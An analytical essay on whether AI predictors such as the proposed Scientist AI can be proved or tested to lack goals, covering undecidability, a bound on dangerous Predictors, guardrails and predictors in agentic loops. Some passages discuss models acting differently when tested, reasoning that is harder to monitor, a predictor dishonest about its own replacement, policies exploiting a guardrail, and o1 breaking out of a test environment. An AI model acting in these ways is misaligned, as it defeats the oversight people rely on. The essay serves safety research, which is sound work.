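Most published criticism concerns the 2025 design, which did not include the axioms. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter argued that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The paper counts a chess-playing AI, but not a classifier, as goal-directed. The commenter replied that a classifier could easily be trained to rate chess moves, and that it would be a player only because somebody labels its outputs "moves". This seems right about the network itself. In the 2026 design, the rule that turns ratings into play by selecting the best-rated move belongs in the Scaffold.

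The commenter also worried that several models of the world might fit the data equally well and give different but consistent answers, and that a superintelligent system could choose between them without anyone noticing. The Bayesian posterior leaves no such choice because it averages over the models according to their probabilities. But a trained network only approximates the posterior, so the worry still applies to the network.

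A respondent who appears to have worked on the paper defended the more modest claim that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, if those outcomes are far in the future, and if the system interacts closely with the world. This spectrum runs from a predictor trained on fixed data to a system trained to raise a company's share price over several years. The critic accepted the spectrum and agreed that the proposals reduce agency, but expected the safeguards to fail against superhuman capabilities. For example, a model that learns to predict deceptive agents might apply the same knowledge to itself.

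Others argued that an oracle becomes an agent as soon as people act on its answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly describes a question-answering system in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text. The respondent replied that an agent selects its outputs to reach an outcome, so it changes them if people start responding differently, while an oracle's outputs depend on what is true, however people respond. This distinction is close to Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent and has the same difficulty with self-fulfilling forecasts, which the respondent explicitly set aside.

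### One source of goals

The axioms describe a training process that does not favour any outcome, but they do not guarantee that the resulting predictor favours none. On LawZero's web page, Bengio and colleagues write that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. The full paper uses the phrase "is given no stake", which is the claim the axioms support.

A symmetric process can have an asymmetric result. The laws governing a pencil balanced on its point favour no direction, but the pencil still falls in one. If training is invariant and the initial networks favour neither side on average, a predictor that pushes the marker towards 5 is exactly as likely to emerge as one that pushes it towards −5, but the axioms don't make either unlikely.

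Another comment in the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives an extreme case, in which developers draw a network's weights at random until they find a network that predicts well. This procedure uses no information about consequences, and it would be invariant if both the random draws and the accuracy test were invariant. Yet the commenter doubted that anyone would consider it safer than ordinary training. If most networks that predict well contain an inner optimiser with its own goals, this procedure will probably find one that does.

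The axioms therefore rule out one source of goals without defining non-agency. The design relies on contextualisation to deal with imitation, and it puts any deliberate pursuit of goals in the Scaffold, where people can inspect it. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding such a Predictor with independent checks and operational controls. Bengio and colleagues address goals that arise by accident by arguing that dangerous predictors are extremely rare among networks with random weights, and that invariant training does not directly favour them. They formalise this argument as a theorem, but its conclusion depends on two quantities that nobody has measured.

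## What can be proved or tested about a trained predictor

Consequence-invariant training, which would run the same way if someone swapped equally probable futures, does not guarantee that the resulting network lacks goals. For more assurance, a developer can check the finished program, prove something about its training, or test its behavior.

### Rice's theorem

If agency is a property of what a program computes, no verifier can read the code of every program and always report correctly whether the program is an agent. This follows from a theorem that the logician H. G. Rice proved in 1953, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies to AI safety. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the input-output mapping that program computes has a given non-trivial property.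 A property is non-trivial if some programs compute a mapping that has it and others compute one that lacks it.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose somebody had a verifier for agency and wanted to know whether program M halts on input i. They could write a new program that takes a chess position, runs M on i, ignores the result, and then chooses a move as a chess engine would. If M halts, the new program plays like the engine, so the verifier classes it as an agent. If M never halts, the new program never produces output, so the verifier classes it as a non-agent. The verifier would therefore decide whether any program halts on any input, which is impossible. If a definition counted the silent program as an agent, the same argument would work with a non-agent in place of the chess engine.

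*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more intuitive version. A program could contain a copy of the verifier, run it on its own code, and then do the opposite of what the verifier reports.

Rice's theorem covers purely behavioural definitions of agency, but not properties of the code itself, such as whether a program has at most 100 internal states, which a computer can check. Mechanistic definitions of agency fall between the two. Checking whether a program's code contains a planning routine is easy but not very informative, because the program might never use it. Whether the program ever uses the routine is undecidable, by almost the same argument as above.

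The theorem rules out only a verifier that gives a correct answer for every program. It allows one that sometimes returns "unknown", like the tool for proving inequalities in Levine's survey. It also allows proofs that a particular program lacks goals, which is easy to prove for a program that prints zero for every input.

### Finite networks and restricted programs

A trained network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so unlike an arbitrary program, it always halts. In practice, its inputs also have a maximum length. A network that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. In principle, a computer could run the network on all of them, record the results in a table, and check any property that can be computed from that table. Melo and colleagues call such a problem "decidable, though untractable". A machine that had checked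 a trillion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁰ of them.

A cleverer method might avoid checking every input, but research on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, suggests that no method will work efficiently in all cases. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer give a particular answer. The problem is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study. It is decidable for some transformers that use fixed-width arithmetic, as real computers do, but it can still be as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time.

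*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any input at all takes doubly exponential time in the worst case when inputs can be any length. This is partly because a small transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), so the shortest input it accepts may be about that long, which is roughly 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10. A maximum input length rules out such extreme cases, and a particular network may be easier to analyse than the worst one.

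Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for a single finite system but objects that a general AI system might modify itself and so become any of infinitely many finite systems. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list all the statements that are true of every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This matters little for the Predictor in the Scientist AI design, because its weights stay fixed after training, but every retrained version would need a new certificate.

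A more practical approach is to write only programs that are easy to check. For example, a programming language without open-ended loops guarantees that every program written in it halts, but it also excludes some useful programs that would have halted. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties, using only operations that preserve those properties. They also suggest a filter, in which a judging program checks each of the network's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a default it accepts. If the network and the judging program both always halt, every released output passes the check, whatever the network does.

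A filter can block impossible outputs, such as a probability of 120 per cent, but it can't guarantee that a predictor isn't an agent, because agency is not a property of single outputs. In the earlier example, a bank is likely to fail only if a high forecast frightens its depositors. Forecasts of 5 and 80 per cent would each be correct if released, so inspecting one of them doesn't show whether the predictor chose it for its effect.

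A restriction that implied non-agency would have to apply to the whole mapping or to how the program computes it. A short formula that predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's pressure and humidity might satisfy such a restriction, since anyone can see that it ignores how readers react to the forecast. However, nobody has yet described a class of programs that is this transparent and can also match the abilities of a large network.

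### Whether autonomy implies undecidability

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims that some questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable. If this were right, a developer could show that a system is not autonomous by showing that every question about its behaviour is decidable. Any network with bounded inputs would pass this test, at least if it kept no memory between uses.

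Azadi defines an autonomous system as one whose internal states do not depend only on its current input, whose actions come partly from its own internal logic, and which can read from and write to its environment. Azadi's proof turns such a system into a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program by reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. The system's internal states control the machine, and the environment serves as the tape. There is no general method for deciding whether such a machine halts, so there is also none for deciding whether the system reaches its goal.

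The main problem is that the proof uses whatever internal states and rules the construction needs, while the definition only requires the system to have some. For example, a garden sprinkler that alternates between two flower beds and skips a bed if the soil is already wet has one bit of memory, a rule and a sensor. It appears to meet all three conditions, but it can't run arbitrary programs. Azadi excludes such cases by adding a premise that the system can achieve arbitrary goals. This premise is not part of the definition, and it nearly assumes the conclusion, because simulating a universal machine is one of those goals.

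The unlimited tape is also a problem, and Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unbounded resources. If the environment can already run any program, some questions about its future are undecidable even if it contains only a stone.

Undecidability doesn't imply agency either. Rule 110 is a row of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. It can run any program, so some questions about its future are undecidable, but it has no apparent goals. A chess engine that searches to a fixed depth has a goal, even though every question about its choice of moves is decidable in principle.

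*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly claims that any sufficiently expressive AI system will have undecidable behaviour. This would apply to a sufficiently expressive predictor as much as to an agent, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Developers can also try to prove properties of the training process, partly through ordinary software verification. Language models are making such verification feasible at a much larger scale, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page. Developers might be able to prove, for example, that the training code never reads any record of what happened after a release, but this would not show what the trained network does.

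Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Their Theorem 5.26 concerns a harmful event H that people specify in advance, such as the system's escape from human oversight. It assumes that the Scaffold includes a *Guardrail*, which withholds an answer if, by the Predictor's own estimates, releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least α compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

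A Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the Guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen amount, A_safe, compared with never answering any question. Suppose H would have probability 1 in 1,000 if the system never answered, and A_safe is ln 2. A Predictor is then dangerous if using it this way would raise the probability above about 2 in 1,000.

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, each containing Predictors with nearly the same training loss, such as between 0.30 and 0.31. Let A be the set of dangerous Predictors and B a loss band. Let ν₀ be the distribution of Predictors before training, when their weights are random, and ν_t the distribution after t steps of training. The bound uses two quantities:

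- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, so ν₀(A | B) ≤ R_shell for every band.
- C_bad limits how much training can multiply that share, so ν_t(A | B) ≤ C_bad × ν₀(A | B) for every band and every step.

The theorem is that, at every step of training,

ν_t(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Every Predictor belongs to exactly one band, so the probability of a dangerous one is

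ν_t(A) = Σ_B ν_t(A | B) ν_t(B).

By the definitions above, ν_t(A | B) is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band. Substituting this gives

ν_t(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ_B ν_t(B) = C_bad × R_shell,

because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before training at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any loss band, and that training multiplies this share by at most 1,000. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. This bound holds even though training moves networks from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, because it applies to each band separately.

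The proof does not depend on neural networks, honesty or consequence-invariance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is algebraic given the assumption about C_bad. If training made every Predictor in some band dangerous, C_bad × R_shell would be at least 1, and the theorem would be true but useless. Its value therefore depends entirely on how small C_bad and R_shell are, and Bengio and colleagues note that neither can be computed directly in practice.

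### How small the two quantities might be

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would require the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user, and that one Predictor in 100 makes any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

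They say that the 1 in 100 is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. A single network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. A Predictor that had never learned to recognise gradual manipulation might misjudge most of the 10,000 replies for that one reason. If one Predictor in 1,000 in some band had a flaw that caused all the necessary errors, R_shell would be at least 10⁻³.

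An appendix to the paper makes the argument about coordination more precise. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space of d dimensions, m of which matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, the harmful dimensions contain a fraction r = m/d of the total squared error on average. The probability that they contain at least some larger fraction v is at most

exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − r))]).

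Suppose that 1 per cent of the dimensions matter, and that a Predictor is dangerous only if those dimensions contain at least 10 per cent of the error. With 10,000 dimensions, the bound is below 10⁻³¹³. With 100 dimensions, it is about 1 in 1,400.

Bengio and colleagues take the number of dimensions, d, to be roughly the number of possible queries, which is astronomically large. But if shared weights cause errors on many queries to rise and fall together, the effective number of dimensions could be far smaller. Bengio and colleagues accept that the argument can fail if harmful errors line up with the most common directions of error.

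Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal in favour of dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them indirectly, for instance if networks that contain inner optimisers learn faster and are also more likely to be dangerous. They suggest testing for such effects by comparing networks with similar losses. If gradients or other features of the training process predicted which networks belonged to a stand-in for the dangerous set, C_bad might be large.

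C_bad is also hard to measure because it compares trained networks with random networks that have the same loss. Random networks almost never predict well, so nobody could collect enough accurate ones to find out what share are dangerous.

The paper also offers a simpler argument that does not need C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe behind the Guardrail. Bengio and colleagues must assume the posterior is safe, because the Guardrail checks one release at a time and small risks can accumulate. With α = 0.01, the Guardrail would allow 1,000 releases that each raised the log-odds of H by 0.009. If these increases added up, the odds of H would be about 8,100 times higher.

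The theorem concerns harm rather than agency, so even a very small bound would not show that the Predictor lacks goals. A Predictor that steered people towards buying umbrellas would count as dangerous only if this made H more likely. A Predictor with no goals would still count as dangerous if its mistakes happened to combine in a harmful way. A bound on harm might be enough for safety, but only if H includes every harm that matters. The definition of "dangerous" also relies on the posterior's estimate of harm, which may miss hazards that the training data don't reveal.

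### What clean tests show

Testing a sample of queries takes much less work than checking all of them. If a system fails on a fraction p of queries, the probability that n independent queries reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Missing data as data* gives the rule as a 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0 to 3/n, for the rate of an event that never occurs in n observations.

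If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million queries a day could fail 300 times a day. Showing that the rate is probably below one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

The calculation assumes that testers recognise every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, warns that finding no adverse events does not show that a treatment causes none, and advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. Steering is especially easy to miss because a forecast that steers events can come true. Consequence-invariance is also hard to test from outside, so Bengio and colleagues describe it as a specification rather than a practical test of a system's outputs.

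The bound also applies only to the kinds of query in the test. Suppose a predictor is honest except when someone asks whether to replace it. A test without such questions will not reveal the problem, whether it contains 10,000 queries or 10 million. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which language models did this. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says that Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced his approach to studying the inside of networks.

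### Trying to refute the theorem's assumptions

Bengio and colleagues propose testing the claim that R_shell is small by training many networks from independent random starting points and recording their losses. Researchers would then try to provoke failures in order to find dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands, especially the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would count against the claim, but finding none would not establish it. For positive evidence, Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics, such as adding random noise to training to sample networks with a given loss.

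Experiments could refute the argument, which is a strength, but their results might be hard to interpret. If researchers found many dangerous networks after training, either R_shell or C_bad could be responsible. By the rule of three, if 100 training runs produced no dangerous Predictor, the probability that another run would produce one could still be as high as 3 per cent. A hundred runs of a large network would be very expensive, and small networks may be too weak to cause the harms in question.

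### Reading goals from inside a network

Inspecting the network might rule out hidden goals even if observing its behaviour can't. Researchers often do this with a *probe*, a small model trained to read some property from a larger network's internal activations. Arghal and colleagues used probes on the language model in their grid experiment to find out what moves it was planning. The probes identified its next move about 66 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to a few per cent for plans of five to seven steps.

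The model's activations held more information about the layout of the grid and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. A researcher who examined only one of these moments would miss some of this information. The case was favourable because the researchers had given the model its goal and knew what to look for. Arghal and colleagues say that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

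Even a successful probe of a predictor might be misleading. A Predictor that forecasts a blackmailer's next letter has to represent what the blackmailer wants, so finding that goal inside the network would not show that the Predictor shares it. A better test would be to change the represented goal. If the Predictor is only modelling the blackmailer, its forecast of the letter should change but its forecast of tomorrow's weather should not. This test needs a reliable way to alter what a network represents, which Arghal and colleagues did not find when they changed single layers.

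A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. Suppose a network learns to assess bridges from vibration data and inspectors' reports, and the inspectors often miss cracks below the waterline. The network might detect these cracks but still call the bridge sound, because that is what an inspector would report. Training can't distinguish an honest answer from an imitation of the inspectors' reports when the inspectors are right, and it favours the imitation when they are wrong.

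In the Scientist AI design, contextualisation addresses part of this problem because the Predictor has to estimate whether the bridge is sound as well as what the inspector said. Training also penalises the Predictor for giving inconsistent probabilities to the Explainer's statements, which should make a false explanation harder to sustain.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because a network may represent things that it can't express in sentences. An inner optimiser might also give coherent explanations while distorting only the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such distortions would have to be coordinated and so would be rare, but this argument again relies on R_shell and C_bad being small.

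Recent evidence suggests that a model's stated reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how it reaches its answers. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The training of these models differs greatly from that of the proposed Predictor, so the trend may not apply to the Predictor. Still, it is a reason not to treat the Explainer's statements as a complete record of how the Predictor reached an answer.

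These changes make it more urgent to monitor internal activations directly. They are also one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety within 18 months. It already uses some tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

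Some of the team's recent work starts with misbehaviour that has already happened, such as attacks by AI systems on real computers, and looks for its cause. Someone trying to certify that a predictor has no goals has no known action to start from, and must search for goals without knowing what they might be or how the network would represent them.

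## Agents built from non-agentic parts

Even if a developer could prove that a predictor has no goals, anyone could build an agent around it with a few lines of ordinary code. The code queries the predictor for the probability of some outcome after each available action, carries out the action that makes the outcome most probable, and repeats. When the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast raised this as an old criticism of Bengio's plan, Bengio agreed that this method works, saying of an honest predictor that "you can actually just produce a policy out of it".

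### A predictor in a loop

Suppose an office has a heater and an air conditioner. Every morning at eight, a program queries a predictor for the probability that the room will be at least 18°C at nine if the program presses the heater switch, the air conditioner switch or neither. The predictor returns 90 per cent for the heater, 5 per cent for the air conditioner and 30 per cent for neither, so the program presses the heater switch. If these probabilities are accurate, the room is warm enough at nine on 90 per cent of mornings, compared with about 42 per cent if the program chose at random.

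The program also logs what it pressed and how warm the room became, and adds the log to the next day's question. The predictor is stateless, so the log is the system's only memory. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires of the two switches without telling anyone, and the next three mornings are cold. If the predictor initially gives such a swap a probability of 1 per cent, each cold morning multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. After three cold mornings, the probability is about 90 per cent. The predictor now gives a 14 per cent chance of a warm room if the program presses the original heater switch and 81 per cent if it presses the original air conditioner switch. The program therefore presses the latter and probably warms the room.

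The program and predictor together are an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, because they change their policy when the effects of their actions change. Without the log, which serves as external memory, they would not be an agent, because the program would press the wrong switch indefinitely unless somebody reported the change.

To test the predictor alone, someone could change the effects of its answers by rewriting the program to carry out the action with the lowest answer, and mentioning this in the question. A predictor with the goal of a warm room would then have a reason to swap its numbers, while one that only reports probabilities would not, because the effect of pressing a switch doesn't depend on how the program chose it.

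MEG, which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does, gives a less helpful result. The whole system always takes the best of three actions, so its MEG towards a warm room is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. The predictor's MEG is zero if nobody acts on its answers. Once the program acts on them, it is also about 1.1 nats, because accurate answers always put the right switch first and only a third of all possible sets of three answers do so.

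| System | Adapts when its outputs have different effects | MEG towards a warm room |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor, with nobody acting on its answers | No | 0 |
| Predictor inside the loop | No | About 1.1 |
| Whole system without a log | Only if someone reports the change | About 1.1 |
| Whole system with a log | Yes | About 1.1 |

The predictor's higher score inside the loop is a false alarm, because connecting the predictor to the program doesn't change it. The connection only lets its answers affect the room.

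### Putting the agency in the Scaffold

Bengio and colleagues do not try to prevent this construction. They put any agency the system needs in the Scaffold, which must choose by explicit, audited criteria, such as accuracy on fixed data or the Predictor's estimates of harm.

An audit of the office program would immediately show its goal, but not what the program will do, because that depends on the Predictor's answers and the list of actions. If the goal were for the thermometer to read at least 18°C, and the list included moving the thermometer, the program might put it on top of the heater. The Guardrail would block this only if it counted as one of the harms people had specified in advance.

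The guarantee covers only the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave for future work the safety of agentic Scaffolds and whether the guarantee still holds when several Predictors interact. They also note that their Guardrail treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice. An agent needs some other cautious default, because doing nothing, though harmless in an office, can be dangerous in an aircraft.

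A loop also makes the Predictor's mistakes more dangerous. With three possible actions each day, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible ten-day plans. Suppose the Predictor wrongly gives one bad plan in 10,000 a 99 per cent chance of success. Someone who asked about a few plans would probably never come across such a mistake. A program that compared all the plans would encounter about six, and would choose one of those bad plans unless a sound plan scored at least as high.

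Bengio raised a version of this problem in the 80,000 Hours interview. If developers train a clever policy separately from the guardrail that checks it, the policy can find proposals the guardrail misjudges, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training. His remedy is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system can reject questions it can't answer reliably. This should help with mistakes the Predictor rates as uncertain, but not with confident ones. In April 2026 he said he was extending the mathematics to an agentic version of the design, but the paper published that July does not cover such an agent.

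### Whether non-agentic systems would be outcompeted

A common objection is that useful AI systems have to run experiments, look things up and adapt to what they find, so a system that acts would outperform one that only predicts.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can do all this even if the Predictor can't. The Scaffold can search databases or run code, as long as the results reach the Predictor only as information for the current question. New documents must go through contextualisation first. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, developers should train it to improve the accuracy of predictions, not to bring about events. The ban on training the Predictor on the consequences of its answers still applies.

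This is a good answer to the claim that such a system could not act. Only experiments can settle whether it would perform as well as a rival trained directly on results. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, reported critics' concern that the design may arrive too late to matter, because leading systems are improving so quickly and cost so much to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but a full-scale model would need billions. Wiblin also doubted Bengio's suggestion that the design might be more capable than current ones, because if it were, companies would be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods.

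### The dispute over tool AI

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed this construction in an email exchange about whether a very capable AI system could work like Google Maps. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sketched a program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome by what the user wants, and reports the best action. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, asked whether it would be trivial to turn this into an agent by adding a main loop. Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely", because a program that could only send data over the internet might achieve less than a well-funded person. He was more worried that someone would use the tool to seize power.

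Karnofsky later made the distinction central to a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on AI risk. In the passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he writes that Google Maps has no utility that it seeks to maximise, although an observer could fit a utility function to its behaviour. He defines a tool as a program that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then summarises the calculation for the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. The two programs differ only in this last step, which is why he thought tools were feasible and why his critics thought they wouldn't remain tools.

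Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that much of the difficulty lies in the last step, which sounds harmless. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of continuations. A tool therefore needs a criterion for selecting an explanation that a person can follow. If the criterion is that the person ends up with accurate beliefs, the tool might tell a patient that death is certain and imminent, and the patient might then despair and die, making the report accurate. If the criterion is a good outcome, the tool might tell people useful falsehoods.

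This objection is strong against a tool that selects its reports by their effect on the reader, because that tool is already selecting outputs by their consequences. It is weaker against a program that only displays the three probabilities for the office. The drawback of the simpler program is that people have to decide for themselves whether to trust the probabilities.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. A good plan uses the resources available to the user, including the tool itself. If the office manager asked how to keep the room warm all winter with the least effort, an accurate answer might be to connect the predictor to the switches.

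### The pressure towards agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools, one of which is economic. If a person's checks take up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. The person also contributes less as programs improve. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

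Branwen's other reason is that agency improves intelligence itself. A system that can choose what data to collect, how long to think and which part of an input to examine can learn more from the same resources. For example, a medical trial that may stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act.

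The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares the best possible systems, which may be quite different from the ones developers train. More importantly, Branwen's notion of agency includes choices that affect only a calculation, such as which words in a sentence to give more weight. Making these choices requires no goal beyond an accurate answer. Choosing experiments does affect the world, but in Bengio and colleagues' design the Scaffold could choose them. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect agentic systems, but much weaker reason to think that every part of them must be an agent.

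Tallinn and Branwen were right that people would soon turn tools into agents. By 2026, companies were selling agents that browse the web, run code and send messages, usually by placing a language model in a loop with tools and some external memory. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies do this because it makes business sense and users want it.

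Language models became general before they became agentic, which is some evidence against the idea that broad ability requires agency. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, written when the models were still "extremely non-agentic", judged both the tool and agent camps "fairly wrong". Its author had expected a system to need agency to become so capable.

Today's agents do not show whether a goalless predictor run in a loop would be safe, because developers also train the models inside these agents on the results of the agents' actions. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes how OpenAI's model o1 broke out of a test environment to fix tests that did not work. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether o1 persisted because of the loop, its instructions or a goal inside the model.

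### Decomposing agency

The office system can be divided further. An effective agent needs goals, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and some means of acting, and each of these could come from a separate part. In the office, the program's question provides the goal, the predictor and the log provide the knowledge, comparing the answers provides the planning, and the switches provide the means of acting.

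People already divide agency among themselves. A client with a goal asks a coach for a plan and then carries it out. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies the knowledge, the planning and the action, but takes the goal from the patient's wishes. An AI system could similarly take a written goal from one source and a description of the situation from another, and return a plan without having any goal of its own.

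The planning part is probably the hardest to keep free of goals. Planning doesn't logically require the planner to want the result, since people can plan for ends they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. But training a system to plan well across many fields might accidentally give it goals that could distort its plans. Parts trained separately may also work less well together than parts trained as a unit, in which case competition would push developers toward jointly trained systems, which are the hardest to inspect.

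### What a specification has to name

The claim "this system is not an agent" is therefore incomplete unless it identifies the system. In the office example, the predictor alone may not be an agent even if the predictor combined with its program and log is one. A specification has to define exactly which computation it covers, including whether the memory and the code that chooses the questions are part of it.

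The specification also has to state the permitted uses, including who may ask questions, which goals the questions may mention, and which answers may lead to action without a person's approval. These limits apply to how the predictor is used, so no proof about its training can enforce them. Bengio acknowledged in his interview with Wiblin that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. Whether the specification holds therefore depends partly on keeping the predictor's weights secure and controlling access to it.

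Finally, the specification has to limit what is fed back to the predictor. Adding the log to the next question is harmless to the predictor, although it makes the whole system more of an agent. Rewarding the predictor for warm mornings is not harmless, because the reward would no longer favour accurate answers. Answers of 90, 30 and 5 per cent lead to the same action as answers of 51, 50 and 49, so they would earn the same reward. If the program also had a rule to leave the heater off unless it was at least 95 per cent likely to work, the reward would favour a predictor that overstated the heater's chance of working. In a frame that includes this training, the predictor's answers would be decisions and the warmth of the room would be their utility, even with the program unchanged.
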